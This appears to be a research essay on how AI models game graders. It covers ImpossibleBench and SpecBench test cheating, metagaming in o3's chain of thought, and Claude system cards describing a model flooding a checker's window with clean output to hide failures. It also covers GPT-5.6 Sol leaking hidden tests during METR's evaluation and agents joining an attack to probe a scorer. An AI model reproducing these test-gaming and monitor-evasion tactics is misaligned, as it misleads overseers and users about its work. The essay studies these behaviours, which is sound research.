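A planted belief can also be shallower than it appears. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies models that learn to reward-hack and then misbehave in other ways too. Prompts during training that presented hacking as acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour. The researchers then used invented documents to teach a model the same idea. The model defended the idea under hostile questioning and in debate, but teaching it this way did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

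This problem is more likely to make Højmark and colleagues' method miss reward-seeking than falsely detect it. If a planted belief has little effect on behaviour, both copies will act alike and the gap will be close to zero. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents did not work. The 78-point gap in the late o3 checkpoint is harder to explain by a failure of the documents.

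### Tests that contradict the task

Models can also cheat on tests they are able to read. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often they do so by making it impossible to pass honestly. It takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the program had to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. Another version of the benchmark keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it.

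The researchers gave the models tests that conflicted with the specification. They told the models to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of cases when one test's expected answer had been altered and in 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming puzzles with one altered answer, it cheated in 2.9 per cent of cases.

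Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer that test required. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it could match two different expected answers at once. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function gave one answer on the first call and another on the second.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the models' access to the SWE-bench tests:

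- With full access, models could read and change the tests. On the contradictory tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 per cent and o3 in 49 per cent.
- With read-only access, they could no longer succeed by editing the tests. This was especially effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing, but models could still cheat in the other ways.
- With hidden tests, cheating fell to near zero.

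The design almost guaranteed the last result, because a model that cannot see a false test cannot know which wrong answer it requires. The few programs that passed seem to have passed because they allowed for a wide range of unexpected tests. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat, but the experiment does not show whether the models would have taken it. Models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks when the tests were hidden, but not when they had read-only access to them.

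Some of this cheating may reflect uncertainty about what the user wants, because real tests are often part of a customer's requirements. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated in more than 85 per cent of cases under either of the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated in 1 per cent of cases and o3 in 33 per cent. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, GPT-5 still cheated in over half of cases under strict instructions, when it was unlikely to have misunderstood which requirement came first.

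Letting models end the task by asking for human help was more effective on those tasks. Cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised average success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

### Scoring the same program on visible and held-out tests

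In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, their 30 tasks can be completed honestly. They range from a small program for reading data files, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines.

Each agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test checks one feature. The researchers then score the finished program on held-out tests that combine the features. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and for every task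 the researchers have a program that passes both sets of tests. They define the gap as

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores. Gaps were generally larger on bigger tasks. The largest gap was 21 points where the researchers' own program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points where it had more than 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the trend that Zhao and colleagues fitted.

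They call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but most of it did not come from deliberate cheating. The clearest exploit was a program meant to compile C code. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the answers there, and scored 97 per cent on the visible tests and zero on the held-out ones. Such cases were rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones.

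*Countdown-Code* (2026), another study with visible and hidden tests, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. It counts a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that would not work on other inputs. By this standard, the compiler is a hack, but a database program that fails on complicated queries may just be badly written. The SpecBench gap therefore measures how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, whatever the cause.

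An agent may also fail the held-out tests because they are harder. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. For the database task, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason or signal to do it. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests the agents could not do the work.

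This also helps explain why more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench but had smaller gaps on SpecBench. Finding a way to pass an impossible test takes skill, so ability helps a model cheat on ImpossibleBench. On SpecBench, ability helps a model build a program that works as a whole, which narrows the gap.

Gaming on SpecBench comes from the way programs are selected as well as from the agent's motives. A search program runs the agent repeatedly and, in some settings, keeps the version with the best visible score. In the compiler task, the agent had earlier written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search program kept the table of stored answers instead because it scored 97 per cent on the visible tests. If the search had used the held-out scores, it would have kept the genuine compiler,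 but each use would have leaked a little information about the held-out tests.

### Opportunity and motive

ImpossibleBench and the experiments with invented documents both provide causal evidence, because the researchers changed one condition and kept the model and tasks the same. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench removed an opportunity for gaming. The invented documents changed what a model expected to be rewarded for, and its behaviour changed even on tasks that contained no information about the grader's preferences. A model can therefore act on a belief, even a false one, about a grader that is completely hidden from it.

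Training appears to strengthen this motive. Besides the o3 and gpt-oss-120b results, Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman (2026) on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. They also cite *Countdown-Code*, which found that cheating in just 1 per cent of fine-tuning examples can lead to severe reward hacking in later reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments varied opportunity and belief together, so it is unclear whether a strongly reward-seeking model that could not see the tests would do honest work or look for another way to score. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it without being told to. A reward-seeking model can also behave well because it believes the grader rewards honesty. With that belief, the late checkpoint broke its promise in only 9 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who relied on this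 would need the model to keep believing that the hidden grader rewarded honesty.

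## Observations of AI systems reasoning about their graders

Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about graders in models and measured how the models' behaviour changed. Developers and outside evaluators have also found models speculating about graders when nobody had planted such beliefs. These observations come from conditions closer to ordinary training and use, but they are weaker evidence about causes because in most cases nobody varied what the model believed.

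### Metagaming and how to count it

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) applies the word to AI models' reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task as presented. Schoen works at Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI.

In one test, a model answers a survey privately and must then give a copy of its answers to an "AI Safety Review Board", which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. In one attempt, the model reasoned that it could lie because the board could not check the copy. It then worried that some "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions.

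Metagaming is broader than knowing that one is being tested. A model that obeys a user only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested. A model can also metagame while being wrong about the scoring. In a test of whether models refuse dangerous instructions, for example, it may recognise the test but conclude that obedience earns the best score. Reasoning about scoring does not count as metagaming if the task itself gives all the available information about how it is scored.

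Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured metagaming in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An automated monitor checked the chain of thought from each attempt and flagged those it classified as containing metagaming. The metagaming rate is the share of attempts flagged, so a passing remark counts as much as several pages of speculation. The rate does not measure how much the reasoning affected the model's actions.

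The models' vocabulary made this reasoning harder to count. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the task, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after the organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with evaluation or deception. A monitor that looked only for words like "grader" or "test" would have missed much of this reasoning.

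### What changed during o3's training

The researchers compared checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of attempts at these tests in which o3 explicitly recognised that it was taking one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during this part of the training, which included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, but metagaming, the broader measure, rose on both kinds of test.

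The model did not become significantly better at telling real tasks from tests when researchers asked it afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may therefore have changed how readily the model thought about tests more than it changed its ability to recognise them. Written metagaming also increased in later OpenAI training runs.

The log-keeping test measures whether a model with a strongly stated goal falsifies the values it records when they exceed a required limit. Metagaming rose steadily over training in this test, while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This counts against the explanation that models mentioned graders more often simply because they wrote more.

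Incentives also affected whether awareness of being evaluated rose over training. In a question-answering test, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The researchers compared this with a version in which a score below the threshold would block deployment. They tried many definitions of this awareness and found a significant rise only when high scores would block deployment.

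So the model had not just picked up a habit of mentioning evaluations wherever they occurred. But the result has more than one explanation. When low scores block deployment, trying hard satisfies both the instructions and any preference for being deployed, so the model has little to reason about. When high scores block deployment, the instructions conflict with that preference, and a model trying only to work out what its developers intended might also reason about the evaluation for longer.

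Behaviour did not reliably worsen as metagaming increased. On the survey test, the rate of misbehaviour was high throughout training and ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from the chain of thought why the model misbehaved, because the reasoning often contained several incompatible accounts of the situation.

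### Why less written metagaming may not mean less metagaming

OpenAI trained o3 further, including safety training, before releasing it. The table compares the late capabilities checkpoint with the released model on three tests. In the impossible coding task, the model has to make a software fix that is impossible, and the test measures whether it falsely claims success.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
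|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log-keeping | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Question-answering, high scores have a cost | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misbehaviour moved in the same direction as metagaming on the last two tests. It fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent on the log-keeping test and rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent on the question-answering test, where misbehaving means doing badly on purpose.

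After safety training, the released model stopped falsifying logs in the log-keeping test, but two explanations fit the fall in metagaming. The model may have learned to be honest for the reasons its developers intended, and so no longer need to think about a grader. Or it may still be working out what the test rewards without writing this down, in which case it could still falsify logs where it thinks no one will check.

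Safety training could produce the second result because it also relies on scores. A model that has learned to predict what earns a high score can pass by changing its prediction from "finish the task" to "be honest". Schoen and Nitishinskaya think a model may learn this change more easily than a new motive. They also warn that penalising metagaming in the chain of thought may teach a model to hide it. They were still working on ways to tell the two cases apart.

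Written metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's recent internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of public ChatGPT traffic. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a conversation can contain many turns and the samples involved different models. Nor are they directly comparable with the rates in the table, which come from another model on tests that mostly set honesty against some other incentive. None of the confirmed cases contained evidence that the model had identified the setting as real use.

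### Grader speculation in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model, calls the model's growing speculation about graders the "most concerning trend" in its training. Anthropic had another Claude model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate how surprising or concerning each was, and researchers then read a selection.

In about 0.1 per cent of episodes, Opus 4.8 considered how to please a grader by departing from the task's stated purpose. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases it worked out the scoring formula from a stated baseline score and optimised for it, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. At that rate, a run of a million episodes would contain about a thousand such cases, and training can reinforce whatever scores well in them.

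In one incident during internal use, a second AI model was checking the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work and telling it to continue as long as there were signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided that the checker was wrong to reject its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced large amounts of clean output to push earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes being checked. Anthropic describes attempts to get around AI graders as very rare.

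The clearest written speculation about graders came from early in training, and Anthropic did not see clear instances in the final model. As with o3's log-keeping, this could mean that the model had stopped thinking about graders or only that it had stopped writing about them. Anthropic therefore also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short English descriptions, sampling fifty points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes.

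In about 5 per cent of the episodes, the tool found signs that the model was aware of a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned one. A second model classified the awareness as "exploitative" in 0.5 per cent of all episodes, meaning that the first model seemed to adapt its behaviour to the grader at the expense of the task. The 0.5 per cent includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading, and many of these may be harmless. Anthropic does not consider these rates precise, because the tool can produce false descriptions and sampling so few points can miss real cases. The result still suggests that reading the chain of thought is not enough to detect this kind of reasoning.

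According to Anthropic, the trend did not lead to worse outward behaviour, and Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. But Anthropic had no evaluation specifically for detecting whether the model was gaming its training. Another Claude model pointed this out when reviewing the draft report, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed grader awareness

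Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, tests whether awareness of a grader affects behaviour. The researchers studied coding tasks used in training, with a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways. They had already grouped the tasks by how easily a model could exploit their graders.

Grader awareness was more common in the tasks with exploitable graders, and it increased there during training. Usually it was only awareness that a grader existed. Exploitative awareness occurred almost entirely in those tasks, and the model almost never wrote about it. This pattern would be expected if training reinforced thinking about the grader only where it raised the score.

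The researchers then weakened the model's internal representation of being graded and watched three habits in the way it presented its work:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common, and the model's training score fell. The content of its solutions changed little, and the researchers saw no large increase in misbehaviour. The model had apparently learned that its graders rewarded these phrases. A user gains little from being told that the model has followed instructions, and may be misled if the work is poor.

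Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic. The researchers also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common and the score fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also encourage these habits. Anthropic did not test whether strengthening grader awareness would make the model cheat more.

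### When cheating decides the measurement

The examples from o3 and Claude are mostly of reasoning, with few consequences for published results. In June 2026, however, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an entire measurement unreliable. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

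METR considers a model to be cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

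The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the treatment of cheating can affect a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the longest tasks in the set, completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent, and the horizon is longer than any task the evaluator tested. Discarding the cheating leaves four successes in six attempts, which also puts the horizon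 beyond the tested range but with much less data. In METR's case, discarding these attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer without doing the work. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate all three estimates. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

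METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved far less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

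### Is guessing what will be checked just competence?

Much of this reasoning has an innocent explanation. Instructions rarely cover everything, and a good employee thinks about what the person who asked for the work will look at. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 4.8 could identify a goal in a web analytics tool by name or by number. Either would have met the request, and it chose the name partly because it thought a grader would find the name easier to defend. The user lost nothing and perhaps got a more readable query. Models in training are also usually right that something will score their work.

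This explanation probably covers most cases, since Anthropic found mostly passive awareness in Mythos 5 and departures from the task in only about 0.1 per cent of Opus 4.8's training episodes. It does not explain why a model would submit an answer it has shown to be wrong or flood a checker with clean output. In those cases, the model follows its guess about the grader in place of the request, rather than using the guess to interpret the request.

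A model uses the same skill to satisfy a grader as to help a user, so its motive is hard to identify from its chain of thought. The motive becomes clear only when the model thinks that nobody will check its work, or that the grader and the user want different things. Højmark and colleagues deliberately created a conflict between grader and user, but in ordinary training such conflicts arise only by accident, often through a mistake in the task.

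One such mistake occurred when a user asked Opus 4.8 to schedule a lesson for a date that, according to the computer's clock, had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and considered how to satisfy the grader. A competent employee would have pointed out that the date had passed and asked what to do.

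## Evolution and groups of agents

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote down guesses about their graders. A group can also come to meet a hidden criterion through selection, without anyone guessing what it is, as the chain of shops did by closing its worst performers and copying its best.

### Selection on a score that nobody understands

Suppose inspectors score the shops in a chain and, without noticing it, give higher marks to brightly lit ones. A shop's score is the sum of its cleanliness, which has a variance of 1 across the chain, and its lighting, which has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to cleanliness. Each year the chain keeps the shops with the best scores and rebuilds the rest as exact copies of them. If both traits follow a normal distribution, each one changes on average by

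S × (covariance of the trait with the score) / (variance of the score),

where S is the average score of the shops the chain keeps minus the average score of all its shops.

The score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and its covariance is 1 with cleanliness and 4 with lighting, so 80 per cent of the gain in score comes from better lighting and 20 per cent from cleaner shops.

The gain in lighting lasts because the copies inherit it. If the useless part of the score came from luck, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, it would disappear at the next inspection.

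Cleanliness still improves in this example, but it can decline if the two traits compete for the same money. Suppose shops that spend more on lighting spend less on cleaning, giving the two traits a covariance of −1.5. For each point the score rises, lighting then rises by 1.25 and cleanliness falls by 0.25. The shops get dirtier each time the chain copies its highest-scoring shops, even though cleanliness still counts towards the score.

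### Research methods that spread because they get published

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, apply this reasoning to research methods. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that the differences affect survival or reproduction, and that offspring inherit them. Laboratories meet all three conditions. Their habits differ, habits that lead to publication help researchers get jobs, and students pick up habits from the laboratories that train them.

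Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat and never change their methods in response to incentives. Each has a power W, the chance that it detects a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its false positive rate, the chance that it finds support for a false hypothesis, is

W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Careful work takes longer, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given period is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. If power is 80 per cent and nobody repeats earlier studies, these assumptions give the following results:

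| Effort | False positive rate | Publications per 100 periods | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In each period of the model, one laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. The new laboratory copies, with occasional small changes, the methods of whichever of ten randomly drawn laboratories has the most credit for its publications. The laboratories began with an effort of 75, but average effort fell steadily and the share of false findings rose.

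Repeating earlier studies slowed this decline but did not stop it, even though journals published every replication and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. When half of all studies were replications, effort still eventually fell to the bottom of the range. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average, but the most successful laboratories were careless ones whose mistakes nobody had caught. Those few had a large influence on the next generation because the model copies the most successful of ten laboratories.

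Researchers in this case know that they are judged partly on their publications, so the criterion is not secret. But they do not need to know which of their habits lead to publications, or that these habits make their findings less reliable.

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger studies. The pattern fits their model, but it would also appear if researchers deliberately chose small studies to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath think both probably contribute. They also accept that fields which reward quality as well as quantity may avoid the decline.

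### Organisms that behave differently in a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve computer programs. One comes from Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Some organisms could perform tasks that earned them faster execution, so they replicated faster. To study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop replication rates from rising. His system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

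Replication rates stayed level at first, but then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they survived the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but random mutations produced a similar ability here, and Ofria's test spread it by deleting the fast mutants that lacked it.

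Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, which removed the clue. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the helpful tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow enough to pass the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster in the main environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates from ancestors to descendants and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

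In another experiment, researchers tried to evolve small neural networks that could learn which items were safe to eat. The best networks ignored nearly all the information about the items. Without noticing, the researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could succeed by eating every second item. Once they randomised the order, this strategy no longer worked.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show what evolutionary selection can produce, but not how often.

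### Eggs that are hard to forge

Similar contests occur in nature. The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in the nests of other species, and its chicks usually outcompete the hosts' own. Hosts remove eggs that look foreign, so selection favours cuckoo finches whose eggs resemble the hosts'. Hosts can counter this mimicry by evolving to spot smaller differences, or by evolving eggs that look very different from one female to another within the same species.

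Variety among host eggs makes them harder to mimic because each nest has its own standard. Cuckoo finches do not match their eggs to particular nests, so an egg that would pass in one nest may stand out in the next. Host females whose eggs have rare patterns are safest, since few parasite eggs resemble theirs. As a rare pattern becomes common, parasites that match it do better, and the advantage shifts to other patterns. The hosts' recognition rules therefore vary between nests and can change over generations.

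Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three host species in southern Zambia. They combined ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern into one scale of how different two eggs look. They placed eggs from other nests of the same species in 221 nests and recorded which the hosts removed. In the table, the rejection threshold is the difference below which a quarter of the removed eggs fell, so a lower threshold means the hosts noticed smaller differences.

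| Host species | Average difference between eggs | Rejection threshold | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | no parasites found at the site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

Prinias laid the most varied eggs but noticed only large differences, while red-faced cisticolas laid the most uniform eggs and noticed the smallest differences. The two defences worked about equally well. The predicted rejection rates come from simulations that paired real cuckoo finch eggs with real host eggs at random, and Spottiswoode and Stevens had only seven cuckoo finch eggs for red-faced cisticolas. Three species are also too few to establish that one defence generally replaces the other.

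The species also relied on different features. Prinias responded to colour and to the size and arrangement of the markings, while red-faced cisticolas responded to a combination of colour and contrast. Both species relied on features that the parasites copied imperfectly.

Both defences probably have drawbacks. A host that notices very small differences may throw out one of its own eggs, and an unusual egg may be easier for predators to see or may overheat in the sun. After people introduced village weavers to places without the cuckoo that parasitises them, the birds' eggs became less varied, which suggests that variety is a disadvantage when there is no parasite.

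Varied eggs can protect host birds even from an excellent mimic. *When perfection isn't enough* reports that African cuckoos, as a population, mimic the eggs of fork-tailed drongos almost perfectly, yet drongos still have a highly effective defence because their eggs vary and they reject foreign ones. If drongos laid ten equally common egg patterns and cuckoos copied all ten perfectly, a cuckoo that chose nests at random would still match the host's pattern only one time in ten.

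### Does every signal stand for something?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, ask whether measures in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology fail for a common reason. They call the general pattern proxy failure. In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. Because the agents compete on the proxy, whatever raises it tends to spread, whether or not it serves the goal. The regulator can be a manager, a government, or a peahen that chooses a mate by his tail. John and colleagues argue that this risk is inherent in goal-oriented systems.

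*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains why a proxy rarely matches its goal. An evaluator has limited time and money, and often has to decide before the information it needs exists. Journal editors, for example, would like to know before publishing a study whether it will replicate. The article adds that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors.

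Critics doubt that some of John and colleagues' biological examples are proxy failures. One is runaway sexual selection, in which a preference for a trait and the trait itself spread together. If females prefer long tails, a female who chooses a long-tailed mate tends to have sons whom other females prefer. The tail then brings her more grandchildren even if it never indicated the male's health, so it has not failed as a proxy for health. The critics consider warning colours a better example. Bright colours can signal to predators that an animal is poisonous, but harmless species may copy them, and how reliable the signal remains depends partly on how much displaying the colours burdens the animal.

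Another objection is that people often rely on proxies without causing them to fail. Dark clouds remain a useful sign of rain no matter how many people carry umbrellas, because relying on the sign does not change the clouds.

Proxy failure is clearest where someone can state the goal separately from the measure. Ofria wanted replication rates to stay level, so he could tell that the organisms passing his test were defeating its purpose. Natural selection has no such purpose, so a cuckoo finch's egg counts as gaming only from the host's point of view.

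### Sharing the cost of a probe

Agents that pool what they learn, as the Uber drivers did, can also share the burden of learning it. Suppose a probe, meaning a deliberate test of how a hidden rule works, takes effort or loses marks worth 10 points, and its result is worth 1 point to each agent who learns it. An agent who ran the probe alone would lose 9 points overall. If fifty agents share the result, it is worth 50 points in total, so the group gains 40. The group benefits overall whenever more than ten agents learn the result.

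Each agent would still prefer someone else to run the probe, but the group can solve this by taking turns. If each of the fifty runs a different probe and shares the result, each gives up 10 and receives information worth 50. The group can also leave the probing to members with little to lose, such as those that expect to fail the test anyway. An evaluator who considers only how much a lone agent would spend to learn the rule can therefore badly underestimate what a group will find out.

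A flaw in the grader can also benefit a whole group whose members don't communicate. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each program by comparing its output with target files. One program deleted the target files. The scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and the others in its population, although they were still broken.

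### When groups learn different things

Different groups of people who pool information may learn different parts of a hidden scoring rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models people who try to work out such a rule from their peers' features and scores, as borrowers might by comparing notes with friends. A group can learn how much a feature counts only if that feature varies among its members. For instance, if everyone has the same level of education, they cannot learn the weight on education by comparing scores. The model assumes that people ignore the parts of the rule they cannot learn.

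The evaluator wants people to improve and must use one rule for everyone. In one of Bechavod and colleagues' examples, a one-unit increase in each of three features raises a person's true quality by 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. One group can learn only about the first and third features, and the other only about the second and third. All the features take equal effort to change, and the squares of the rule's weights can sum to at most 1. The best hidden rule gives all three features the same weight because the third, although it adds least to quality, is the only one that both groups will work on.

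Under this rule, each group's quality rises by about 0.58. If the evaluator instead published a rule with the weights 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, each group would improve by 1. Secrecy reduces both groups' possible improvement by about 42 per cent. The loss can also be unequal. If the second group could learn only about the third feature, the best hidden rule would raise its quality by only 0.24, compared with 0.71 for the first group.

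A rule that maximises total improvement can even make one group worse. In another of their examples, the rule gives a feature a negative weight because this leads the first group to improve. The second group can learn only about that feature, so its members reduce it, which for them also reduces a second feature that their true quality depends on. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the relative effort needed to change different features is the same in both groups, so in this model a difference in information alone can make improvement unequal but cannot make a group worse.

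The researchers also applied the model to credit card data from Taiwan and to the Adult dataset, a standard set of personal records. With equal costs, every group improved, but by different amounts. In the model's units, the gap was 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else in the Adult data, but only 0.05 between two education groups in the Taiwanese data. The researchers guessed which people would share information, and the model determined what each group could know, so these figures are not based on observing people learn.

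Bechavod and colleagues see this as a reason for transparency. They prove that the most accurate rule harms neither group if everyone knows the rule, so a lender that cares mainly about accuracy could publish its rule and still help applicants improve. All of this assumes that applicants who change their features really improve and are not just gaming the rule.

### Failures that involve several agents

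Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five ways in which an agent that optimises a measure can fail because of what other agents do:

- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in one another's way, as when scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
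- Adversarial optimisation: one agent learns how another makes decisions and seeks out the cases it handles worst. A chess program might choose the openings that its opponent plays badly.
- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent gives another false evidence or hides true evidence. A seller might post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from writing any.
- Goal co-option: one agent gains control of the system that another runs on and changes its goal, its data or its output.

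Accidental steering does not require anyone to understand the whole system. Suppose a fish population can survive a total catch of 100 tonnes a year, and ten regions each catch 9. If one region catches 2 tonnes more, the total is 92 and the population survives. If all ten do, the total is 110 and the population collapses, although each region raised its own catch only slightly. Manheim also counts the spread of weak research methods as accidental steering.

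Very simple programs can produce such failures. Manheim cites two automated pricing programs on Amazon that responded to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

He argues that such failures are unavoidable in complex systems because no agent can have a complete model of all the others. His evidence is simplified models and individual examples, so it cannot establish how common the failures are. He also notes that his list leaves out cases where several agents coordinate to manipulate a system.

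Such coordination lets agents find out more, but it can also spread a mistaken belief through the whole group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared information, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They joined the attack largely to learn how a hidden automated scorer worked, and partly because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers.

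## Designs that reduce gaming, and what they cost

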